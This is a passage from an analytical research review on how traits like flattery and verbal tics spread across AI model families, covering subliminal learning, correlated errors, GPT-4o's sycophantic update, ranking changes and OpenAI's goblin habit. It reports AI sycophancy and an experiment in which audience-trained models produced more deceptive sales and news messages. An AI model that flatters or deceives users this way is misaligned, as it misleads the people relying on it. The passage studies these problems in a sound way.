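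The tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls when the researchers removed the default system prompt, but their internal activity still showed a trace of the preference on every test question. Adding the shift in a student's internal activity to the untrained base model made it mention owls, even without the system prompt.

A model can therefore carry a trait without showing it, so a trait that disappears and then returns is weaker evidence of attraction. If a parent seems blunt and its child flatters, training may have created the flattery, or the parent may have passed on a tendency that appears only under the child's system prompt. Researchers should at least test the parent under that prompt before counting the flattery as newly acquired. Students may also acquire traits related to the teacher's, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), so a trait that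 is new to a lineage may still come partly from the parent.

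## Why separately developed model families share traits

When unrelated animals have the same trait, biologists usually suspect selection. For example, vertebrates and cephalopods evolved eyes separately because sight helped both survive. Researchers who study culture have often taken similar customs in distant societies as a sign of attraction instead. Both inferences assume that the groups acquired the trait independently. This is hard to establish for AI models because developers use much the same web text, train on answers from each other's models and compete for the same users.

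### Five routes to a shared trait

| Route | Example | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Same learning bias | Similar architectures make the same pattern easy to learn | Attraction |
| Same training data | Two developers use the same human text | Attraction |
| Borrowing | One developer trains on answers from another's model | Inheritance |
| Same tastes among raters | Raters at both companies prefer agreeable answers | Attraction if the ratings train the model, selection if they decide which model to keep |
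| Same market | Users leave blunt chatbots, and developers build on the others | Selection |

Borrowing often involves selection, because a developer has to choose a model to borrow from. If developers choose flattering models more often, that is selection, even if they choose them only for their ability. The new model may also flatter more than its teacher, which adds transformation.

The market route can also involve both selection and transformation. A company that loses users may keep its blunt model as the starting point but train the next version to be more agreeable, and that change counts as transformation in the Price equation. Even a shared learning bias can result from selection, since most developers adopted the transformer, the standard design for language models, after it had outperformed its rivals.

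### Galton's problem

In the 1880s, the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs in more than 300 societies and found that certain customs tended to occur together. Francis Galton objected that some of the societies might have copied the customs from each other or inherited them from a common ancestor. Tylor therefore couldn't know how many of his cases were independent.

If each model family has a 20% chance of developing some verbal habit by accident, ten independent families would all develop it about once in ten million times. But if nine of them trained on the tenth family's answers and picked up its habits, all ten would have it 20% of the time, and their similarity would count as only one observation.

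Statisticians estimate the number of independent cases with a formula. If n cases have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

n_eff = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.5, ten families count as 1.8, and no number of further families would bring the total above two.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent judges, compared with 5.79 for human annotators. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions that had divided people to a similar degree, the correlation fell to 0.06, which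 suggests that question difficulty explains little of it.

The formula measures dependence but not its source. Families that learned from the same human text are also correlated, although nothing has passed between them. If ten such families shared a habit, that would be good evidence that this text produces it, but it couldn't show whether different text would too.

### Similar answers to open-ended requests

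Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and described the results for 25 of those models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers scored how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated answers get 0.1 to 0.2 and identical ones get 1. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from different companies, scored 0.81. When asked to describe phone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

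In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to unrelated requests are too weak a baseline, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if they express different ideas. For such pairs, like one answer comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief, they found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The lowest average similarities between models are therefore about what we would expect from models with different ideas.

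Some excess similarity remained. In one test by Jiang and colleagues, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8 for similarity, compared with 20% to 32% of the critics' pairs that expressed different ideas. The critics also labelled 2,150 of the original answers to a request for a metaphor involving time and found a river in 90% of them.

People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be repeating a human habit. Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

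The Hivemind study can't exclude any of the five routes, because it compares finished models whose developers disclose little about their training. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination by text from other models as possible causes but leave the question open.

### Shared mistakes

Scholars who reconstruct a manuscript's history look for shared errors, because two copies with the same odd mistake probably have a common source. Correct readings are less useful because copies can share them without being closely related. The method fails if the mistake is so easy to make that two scribes could make it independently.

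Models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

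Common ancestry explains some of the shared traits. In the larger dataset, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture, with other factors held fixed. One pair in the smaller dataset looks like a case of Galton's problem. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the models were related. Until the match is explained, it would be safer to count the two as one case.

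More accurate models agreed on more of their mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. That could mean that better training leads models to the same errors. But random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also produce this pattern, since good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

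Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same tendency in newer models that judged which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they gave only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as strongly correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40), so descent within a company can't be the main cause there. Descent seems to matter more in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated product labelling that reports correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them.

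Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models with a common form of reinforcement learning to test whether later training causes correlated errors. The average correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This is evidence that the method alone is not enough to cause the correlation, but the researchers trained only small sets of added weights, and companies train their leading models far more heavily.

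A study from September 2026 connects similar answers with shared mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used answers to 100 open-ended requests from 38 models by 20 providers. They measured how much smaller two answers become when a program compresses them together. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is both texts joined, the distance between x and y is:

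[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))]/max(C(x), C(y))

For example, if each answer compresses to 400 bytes and the joined text to 500, the distance is 100/400, or 0.25. The researchers then shuffled the bytes within each answer, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled distances did not predict. This remainder reflected the order and structure of the text more than its length or its mix of characters.

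Pairs of models that were further apart on this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten sets of test questions, after adjustments for ability and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was −0.22, but it shrank to −0.13 and −0.11 with two better measures of meaning, so the link is modest. When the researchers removed each model's own average from the distances and the errors, the correlation was somewhat stronger, at −0.26. This step would mostly remove the effect of a pull that acted equally on all models, so something that particular pairs share, such as data, a design or a teacher, may also matter.

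Tieman and Markou suspect that shared data, architectures and training methods, and perhaps distillation, made the models so alike. They offer this as an intuition, and their design doesn't rule out any of these causes.

### Similar internal representations

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they come to represent the world internally in the same way, even if some learn from images and others from text. If that is right, the world these models learn about would be a strong attractor.

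Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of the evidence for convergence came from how researchers measured similarity. Some scores rise with the size of a model's internal representations, even when two models have nothing in common. Deeper models also have more layers to compare, so reporting the best match between any two layers makes a high score more likely. Gröger and colleagues estimated these effects by shuffling which inputs they compared. After they corrected for the effects, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, but models still agreed about which items were each other's nearest neighbours. Two models might both place "dog" next to "wolf" without agreeing on how far apart they are. Copied answers are unlikely to explain such agreement between an image model and a language model.

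Architecture alone can make models look alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained models scored 0.86 on centered kernel alignment, a common measure of similarity, while trained models scored 0.61. Untrained models have seen no data, ratings or users, so their similarity can only come from their design or from the measure. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure gives inflated scores, so part of both results may be an artefact.

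Training on the same data does not always make models more alike. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) reports that copies of one model with different random starting points can become less alike during training, even as each fits the data better.

The clearest case of attraction is in how models represent numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the numbers from 0 to 999 and found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in every kind of language model they tested. The same patterns appeared in how often each number occurs in the training text, where round numbers, for example, would stand out.

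The researchers then trained models of about 300 million parameters from scratch, changing one thing at a time. When they replaced each number in the text with a random one, drawn according to the original frequencies, the repeating patterns remained, but a simple classifier could no longer tell from the representations whether a number was odd or even. With the original text, the classifier did this almost perfectly for a transformer and no better than chance for an LSTM, an older design. The repeating patterns therefore come from the data, while the more useful representation also requires a suitable architecture.

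This design excludes human ratings, the market and deliberate distillation, so it gives much stronger evidence of attraction than a comparison of commercial models. But it concerns a simple statistical feature, and flattery may well arise differently.

### Three isolated groups

Selection can also make separate groups alike, as Mesoudi shows in a second simulation. It has three groups of ten people and an intuitive but useless trait called X, for which Mesoudi's example is bloodletting. From X, people can move into any of three lines of better solutions, A, B and C, which might stand for herbal medicine, modern drugs and surgery. Each line has five steps, such as A1 to A5, which people must take in order. Every step works better than the one before it. At any step, C works better than B, and B better than A.

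As in Mesoudi's first simulation, people copy either the most successful person or a random one, but here they copy within their own group. They may then slip one step forwards or backwards along the line. When transformation operates, it makes slips towards X more likely. People can also migrate to another group, taking their trait with them.

With transformation alone, all three groups end up at X. With selection alone, they typically end at the top of different lines, such as A5, B5 and C5. A group at A5 can't reach C5 in small steps, because it would first have to return to X through worse and worse solutions. With selection and a little migration, someone eventually brings C5 to the other groups, and everyone adopts it. An observer who saw only the end would find three identical groups both after transformation alone and after selection with migration.

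Selection can lead groups to the same solution without migration if there is only one good solution, as in Mesoudi's first simulation. Groups may also match by chance. If each line were equally likely to win, three isolated groups would all end up with the same one about 11% of the time. More migration isn't always better. Mesoudi cites experiments and models in which groups in full contact settled too early on a poor solution.

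For AI models, the equivalent of migration between populations is borrowing another company's answers or training methods. Suppose three companies keep users in different ways, one with praise, one with jokes and one with detailed explanations. Each might keep refining its own approach, but if praise works best and the companies copy each other, all three will end up with flattering models. Flattery could therefore be either the habit that training falls back into or the most successful product feature.

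### Evidence that separates the routes

Dates of first appearance can rule out some borrowing, since a family can't have borrowed a trait from a model that did not yet exist. Fu and colleagues found their repeating number patterns in GloVe and FastText, two word-representation methods published in 2014 and 2017, before chatbot text filled the web. It is weaker evidence when a second family acquires a trait after the first, because it may have borrowed the trait or its developer may have begun to use similar ratings. The relevant date is when the developer collected the training data, which can be long before the model's release.

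Records of where a model's training data came from are better evidence, but few developers publish them. The Allen Institute for AI does for Olmo 3. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses these records to compare three lines of models built from one base model. The Think line was trained on about 2.3 million examples written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line started from an early Think model and was also trained on answers from several sources, including OpenAI's GPT models. The RL-Zero line was trained only by reinforcement learning, without answers from other models.

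Karouzos and colleagues found that, across 15 tasks, the finished Think and Instruct models kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety of meaning, while the RL-Zero models kept 93%. This fits the idea that borrowing answers from teacher models narrows a model's own answers. But RL-Zero also skipped two stages of training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of borrowed answers from the effect of those stages. A direct test of borrowing would measure whether the models had moved closer to their teachers, as well as how varied their answers were.

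The records show that counting Olmo, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT as four independent families is the mistake Galton described. A family tree reconstructed from models' answers is a poor substitute for these records.

Mesoudi also recommends looking for intermediate forms. Selection with migration should leave traces of earlier, less effective versions, like those that exist for the violin's sound holes, whereas a group can fall back to X without any such history. This test works less well for AI models, because attraction can also produce intermediate forms, for example if training closes a quarter of the gap to an attractor in each generation. Traces of rejected alternatives, such as a company's unreleased blunt versions or a rival style that disappeared after contact with a more successful one, would be more informative.

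Researchers could use models trained on old text to rule out borrowing from other AI models. *Chronologic* (2026) tests Talkie-1930, a model trained on text from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes another model trained on historical text. Researchers could train such a model further on modern human ratings and see whether it starts to flatter. If it did, the habit could arise without chatbot text from the web or modern writing in general. The further training would have to exclude example answers from current chatbots, because those would reintroduce borrowing.

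Comparing base models with their tuned versions can show when in training a trait arises. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that two series of models already gave very similar answers to each request after the first stage of tuning, before any training on preferences, so this kind of sameness doesn't require raters' tastes. Base models showed it too if the prompt began like a chatbot's reply, with "Sure! Happy to help." With that opening, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

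Fortier and colleagues also tried to teach Llama 3.1 new metaphors. They fine-tuned it on about a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich, but the model still compared time to a river most often. It adopted the sandwich metaphor only when the researchers repeated the example five to seven times. But a single example of a metaphor the model already favoured was enough to make that metaphor more common. A few borrowed answers may therefore strengthen a habit the model already has but not introduce a new one.

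These results favour attraction during the original training, though they don't prove it. Recent base models were probably trained on a good deal of chatbot text from the web, so borrowing could have happened before any tuning. Later training also matters. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 and found that the tuned versions produced much less varied stories, even though each pair had the same architecture and original training data.

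Flattery may spread differently from metaphors. In Parikh's comparison, the extra agreement with tentative users appeared only after later training, which suggests it came from the ratings, rewards or example answers used at that stage. But most of those series came from the Allen Institute for AI, whose Olmo 3 models were trained partly on answers from other companies' chatbots, so the models could have inherited the habit from those chatbots. Researchers could test this by training base models from several families on the same human ratings, with no answers from existing chatbots, and checking whether they all begin to flatter.

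## How traits respond when deployment incentives change

If flattery spreads by selection, it should become rarer once it no longer helps models get adopted, because users and developers will switch to blunter models. Each existing model should stay as flattering as before. If training produces flattery, new models should keep flattering until the training changes. A developer can also deliberately retrain a model to flatter less. Flattery then declines within a single line of models, perhaps in weeks, and sometimes before any users have left, because developers can anticipate the change in incentives.

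If a trait persists after it loses its advantage, that is only weak evidence of attraction, because selection is slow. If 80% of models flatter and flatterers begin to have 10% fewer descendants than other models, their share takes about 13 generations to fall to 50%. An observer can get an answer sooner by checking whether the new descendants of blunt models flatter.

### Change between models and within them

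Suppose model A gets 80% of all use and flatters in 60% of its answers, while model B gets 20% of use and flatters in 20%. The average flattery rate, weighted by use, is (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.52. If users move until each model gets half of all use, the average falls to 0.40, although neither model has changed. It also falls to 0.40 if nobody moves but A's developer retrains it to flatter in 45% of its answers.

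In general, let s be a model's share of use and z its rate of flattery, with a prime for the later values. Then:

change in the average = Σ (s′ − s)z + Σ s′(z′ − z)

The first sum is the change between models, and the second is the change within them. This is the Price equation, with each model's fitness equal to its new share of use divided by its old share. The first sum therefore measures selection by users, not by developers choosing which models to build on.

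If users move and A's developer also retrains it, the average falls to 0.325. In the formula, 0.12 of the fall comes from change between models and 0.075 from change within them. An equally valid version weights the change within models by their old shares, which swaps the two figures. Researchers can report both results or average them, which here splits the fall equally.

The change is harder to classify when a developer withdraws A and moves its users to a successor. It is between models if A and the successor count as two, and within one model if the product they both run counts as a single continuing model.

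### Natural experiments

Researchers usually can't change what makes a model successful, but they can study changes that others make, such as a new law. In an interrupted time series, they measure a trait repeatedly before and after the change and compare the later values with the earlier trend. For example, suppose a law applies to certain companies, and their models flattered users in 50%, 48% and 46% of answers in the three quarters before it took effect and in 38% in the quarter after. The earlier trend would have brought the rate down to 44%, so the law appears to account for 6 percentage points of the 8-point drop.

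Something else may have happened in the same quarter, such as a scandal that made every developer more careful. Comparing the results with those from developers or countries the law doesn't cover can remove such shared influences. If flattery there also went from 50% to 46% and then fell to 42%, the estimated effect shrinks to 4 points. This comparison assumes both groups would have continued in parallel without the law, so researchers check whether they were moving in parallel beforehand.

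If similar laws take effect at different times in several states and flattery falls after each one, a single coincidence can't explain all the falls. But developers may retrain before a law takes effect, in which case part of the fall would come before that date.

These designs can show whether a new incentive changed the average, but researchers still have to work out how much of the change came from users switching models and how much from developers altering them.

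User ratings are a risky measure for such studies because people's standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million blind votes on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024, using only pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it rose even among votes from the same network address. During 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Voters had apparently become harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better.

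An interrupted time series of raw ratings could therefore show a decline in a model that had not changed. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by using fixed models as a reference. When they estimated each month's harshness from other models' votes and subtracted it, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

Switching automatic graders can also distort a measured trend. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the share of prompts testing whether a model follows instructions fell sharply in 2025. Most of the drop came from switching to a stricter AI model for labelling the prompts. Conlon and Schwardmann also had to change graders in their survey of flattery, because Anthropic had withdrawn the one they started with. Grading some of the same answers with both graders would show how much of a change comes from the switch.

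### GPT-4o from update to retirement

OpenAI began releasing its flattering update to GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. OpenAI says it began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later, so the episode lasted five or six days.

Selection among companies could hardly have worked so fast. OpenAI gave the model's behaviour, not a loss of users, as its reason for the rollback, and users who tried the update before release had liked it. The release and withdrawal of the flattering version was a change between models if each version counts as a separate model, or a change within one model if all versions of GPT-4o count as the same model. Either way, the rollback can't show whether training would have made the model flattering again, because OpenAI restored an old version instead of training a new one.

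The company then changed both selection and training. It said it would test candidate versions for sycophancy and treat bad results as a reason not to release them, which is selection. For GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, it also scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, which is transformation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average sycophancy score on a fixed test set fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for its replacement, gpt-5-main. In an early trial, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

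The trial compared the two models on live traffic over the same period, so a change in what people asked probably doesn't explain the drop in flattery. A developer can therefore greatly reduce flattery from one model to its successor. However, if the test used the same kind of score as the training reward, GPT-5 may have partly learned to avoid only the flattery that the scorer recognised. It's also unclear how much the April episode contributed, since the figures come from one company and there is no comparison group.

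OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrived, and some users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI brought the model back as an option within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it, for example in their work. Many also objected to losing their choice of model.

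The protest shows that users can keep a model in service after its developer has decided to drop it, which is selection, but it doesn't show that they were selecting for flattery. Users also praised GPT-4o's creativity and dependability, so flattery might have been hitchhiking on those traits. The posts came from only 381 accounts. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) uses a larger sample of 61,846 posts up to March 2026, but people who post under a campaign's hashtag are not typical users.

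Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests that the protesters were unusual. Participants, who did not know which model they were using, rated GPT-5.2 as more useful and enjoyable than GPT-4o and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want it again. But a few short conversations can't reproduce months of attachment, so the experiment and the protest may both reflect real preferences.

By January 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to OpenAI (2026), which retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February. Because OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default, this figure doesn't measure a choice between models offered on equal terms, though it looks like a model losing share while staying the same, as selection predicts. Wu adds that from September 2025, ChatGPT could move an emotional conversation to another model regardless of which one the user had picked. To weight models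 by use, an observer would need to know which model actually answered.

The protest also affected later models. OpenAI says that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Part of GPT-4o's style could therefore survive in its successors after almost everyone had stopped using GPT-4o. User counts would show the old model's decline but not this influence.

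### Flattery in other releases

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested eight Gemini models from three generations on the same 350 prompts, all designed to encourage answers that please the user. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (highly sycophantic). Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43. In the next generation, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1.71 and the larger 2.5 Pro averaged 1.94. The average then fell to 1.42 for Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview.

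A constant pull from training would not by itself produce a rise followed by a fall, and selection had little time to act between one company's successive releases. A change in how Google trained each generation is a more likely explanation, but the scores don't show what prompted it. The judge was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which was also the model with the lowest score. A second judge from another company largely agreed with it. The human check was weaker, since Keough was one of the five raters and three others were family members.

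Keough also found that an instruction to put truth above agreement lowered the average across all models from 2.21 to 1.16. A developer can therefore respond to a new incentive without retraining a model or waiting for users to leave. Researchers studying such a response should test each model with and without its usual system prompt, because the model's descendants could inherit a tendency that the prompt only hides.

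Conlon and Schwardmann found no comparable rise and fall across the industry. Every model raised more points for what the user was inclined to do than against it. Since 2024, their measure has changed by −0.24 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.77). If the GPT-4o episode made developers more cautious in general, the effect was too small or brief to appear as a trend.

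The survey is consistent with OpenAI's results. It gives every model equal weight, while a change to ChatGPT's default model affects hundreds of millions of people at once, so the average weighted by use could have fallen sharply while the unweighted average stayed flat. The two also measured different things, since a model can stop gushing about a plan and still list mostly arguments for it. Finally, fitting a straight line is a poor way to detect a sudden change that later reverses.

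A lower sycophancy score may not mean that a model has become more honest. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopted a position when the user endorsed it and when a reliable source did. Models that gave in more to users also adopted the source's position more often, and the correlation was 0.90 among open-weight models. An instruction against sycophancy can therefore lower the score partly by making a model stubborn. Researchers who track sycophancy after a reform should also check that models still change their answers when given good reason.

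### New rules for public rankings

The operators of a public ranking can quickly change its formula while the models and votes stay the same. On 28 August 2024, LMSYS (2024), which then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced style control, a version of the ranking that adjusted for length and formatting. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first with chatgpt-4o-latest, and Llama-3.1-405B rose to third. According to Arena, a later version that also adjusted for emojis and tone lowered Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7.

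These changes could help separate selection from attraction because they affect a model's rank without directly changing what people like. If developers choose which models to build on by rank, they should move away from models that format heavily, even though those models are the same as before. If developers train for rank, their next models should use less formatting. If formatting comes mainly from human ratings used in training, new models should keep it, because raters' tastes haven't changed. Voters' tastes do seem fairly steady, since LMArena found little change in the weight they gave to style between April and July 2025.

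To run this test, researchers could measure formatting in models released before and after August 2024 and count the models built from each. Style control began as an alternative to the main ranking, but by October 2026 it was the default view, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. The change in incentives was presumably larger once it became the default, so researchers would need to allow for a gradual start. A comparison group is also hard to find, because every developer in the ranking faced the new rules at the same time. Researchers might be able to use models built for purposes that the ranking doesn't cover.

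Two years later, in the French arena that Zilinskas and colleagues studied, adjusting for formatting still significantly changed the ratings of 87 of 116 models. Models therefore still differed in how much they formatted, but a single survey can't show whether formatting had become more or less common since 2024.

Developers can also adapt to a ranking before the public has used a model. In April 2025, Meta submitted to LMArena a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer and announced a change to its own policies. The ranking gave Meta a reason to make the model more appealing, but the appeal came from further work on one model, not from competition between models.

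Changes to the voting page can shift scores in ways that look like changes in the models. A new interface on 27 May 2025 let people continue a conversation with a new pair of models after voting, and about 30% of votes cast in it came from these later rounds. Including those votes lowered the scores of every Gemini model and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A study of new ranking rules would have to separate the effects of the rules from the effects of the interface, for example by counting only the first vote in each conversation.

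### Companion-chatbot laws

Legislators change incentives more directly. California's governor approved SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* summarises the main duties: operators must tell users they are talking to an AI, have procedures to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, protect minors, and report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue, which gives operators a financial reason to comply.

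None of these duties limits flattery, so the law should affect flattery less than the behaviour it names. This makes flattery a useful comparison. If a companion app's responses to users in crisis improve after the law takes effect but its flattery doesn't change, the law is a plausible cause. If both change by the same amount, the cause is probably something broader, such as a new base model.

The date when incentives changed is difficult to choose because an operator might respond to any stage of a bill. Digital Policy Alert lists the bill's introduction on 30 January 2025, its adoption by the legislature on 11 September, its entry into force on 1 January 2026, and the start of annual reports on 1 July 2027. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, after the legislature adopted the bill but before the governor signed it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says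 the update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

The timing fits a response to the coming law, and the change occurred within one model line, as it would with deliberate retraining. But OpenAI had announced in August, before the legislature adopted the bill, that it was working on this problem. Researchers using an interrupted time series that started in October would attribute all of the improvement to whatever happened that month. They would need measurements from well before the vote and records of why the company acted.

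Comparing California with other states is also unreliable. Companies often offer the same model everywhere, so a law in one state can change what users in every state receive. If flattery fell equally in California and Texas, the comparison would show no effect, even if the law had caused the whole fall. Comparing groups of users within an app may work better. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that New York passed a companion-chatbot law before California did, but that California's was the first with protections specifically for minors. Researchers could therefore check whether an app's behaviour changed more for minors than for adults after January 2026.

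### Models trained to win an audience

In an experiment, researchers can set the incentive themselves. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three competitive tasks: selling products, campaigning for political candidates and posting about the news. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, each played by GPT-4o mini with a different personal history, then chose the message they preferred.

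El and Zou trained the model in two ways. The first was to fine-tune it on the messages most of the audience preferred. The second, called text feedback, also trained it to predict what each audience member thought of both messages. A separate model, GPT-4o, then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories for misleading or harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback.

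| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| News posts, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| News posts, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. In one example, the product description of a watch case didn't mention its material, but the trained model advertised "soft and flexible silicone". Both models also used more populist rhetoric in campaigns and more often encouraged harmful behaviour in news posts. When El and Zou showed 925 pairs of sales messages to people, the people chose the trained Llama's version 56.2% of the time, so the gains with the audience did not come only from the simulation.

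Some of the paper's large percentage increases are small in absolute terms. The 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's news posts is a rise of about three percentage points. In sales, Qwen's misleading messages rose from roughly 9 in 1,024 to 13, which could easily be chance. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from training on preferred messages and the deception figure comes from a different run that used text feedback. The run that produced that sales gain increased deception by only 5.7%.

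Popularity and deception did not always rise together. Llama's news posts became more popular and less deceptive, while Qwen's sales messages became slightly more deceptive with almost no gain in popularity. Fine-tuning might therefore have caused part of the change regardless of what the audience preferred. El and Zou could test this by training another copy of each model on messages picked at random.

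The experiment shows that models can respond to an incentive through training, but it doesn't show selection among models. The simulated audience selected only among messages, and each starting model had one trained successor for each task and method, so the whole rise in deception came from transformation.

Testing for selection would require honest and deceptive versions of the same model to compete for sellers. Researchers could then penalize deception, for instance by having the audience punish false claims. If sellers switched to the honest version, selection would lower the average level of deception. If developers retrained the deceptive version on the new audience's choices, the average could fall even if no sellers switched.

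## Two cases: OpenAI's goblins and the spiral personas

In two cases, people noticed an odd trait spreading and left enough evidence to test it in several ways. The first trait is a verbal habit in OpenAI's models. The second is a type of mystical persona that users carried from one company's chatbot to another's.

### Goblins at OpenAI

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since GPT-5.1 came out, and its use of "gremlin" 52%. The models mostly used the words in metaphors.

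Staff and users noticed a bigger rise with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI traced it to Nerdy, an optional personality whose system prompt called for a playful mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. It mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. That seems right, but the clustering is weaker evidence that training was the cause, because a prompt that asks for playful language might produce goblins without any special training. The reward OpenAI used to teach the Nerdy personality provides better evidence. The company compared training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to score the answers with those words higher.

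Comparing answers to the same task controls for subject but not style. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways, so the goblins may have been hitchhiking on playfulness. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answers and scoring them again. OpenAI also doesn't give the size of the advantage or the number of datasets. If there were 21 datasets, 76.2% would be 16 of them, and chance alone would produce 16 or more about 1.3% of the time.

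The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. The Nerdy reward didn't apply to answers written without the prompt, so the model must have carried the habit over from answers written with it.

OpenAI thinks recycled answers then reinforced the habit. Rewarded answers contained goblins, the model mentioned goblins more often, and some of its answers became examples for further fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, so GPT-5.5 could have inherited the habit through these recycled answers. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

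### What happened when OpenAI removed the causes

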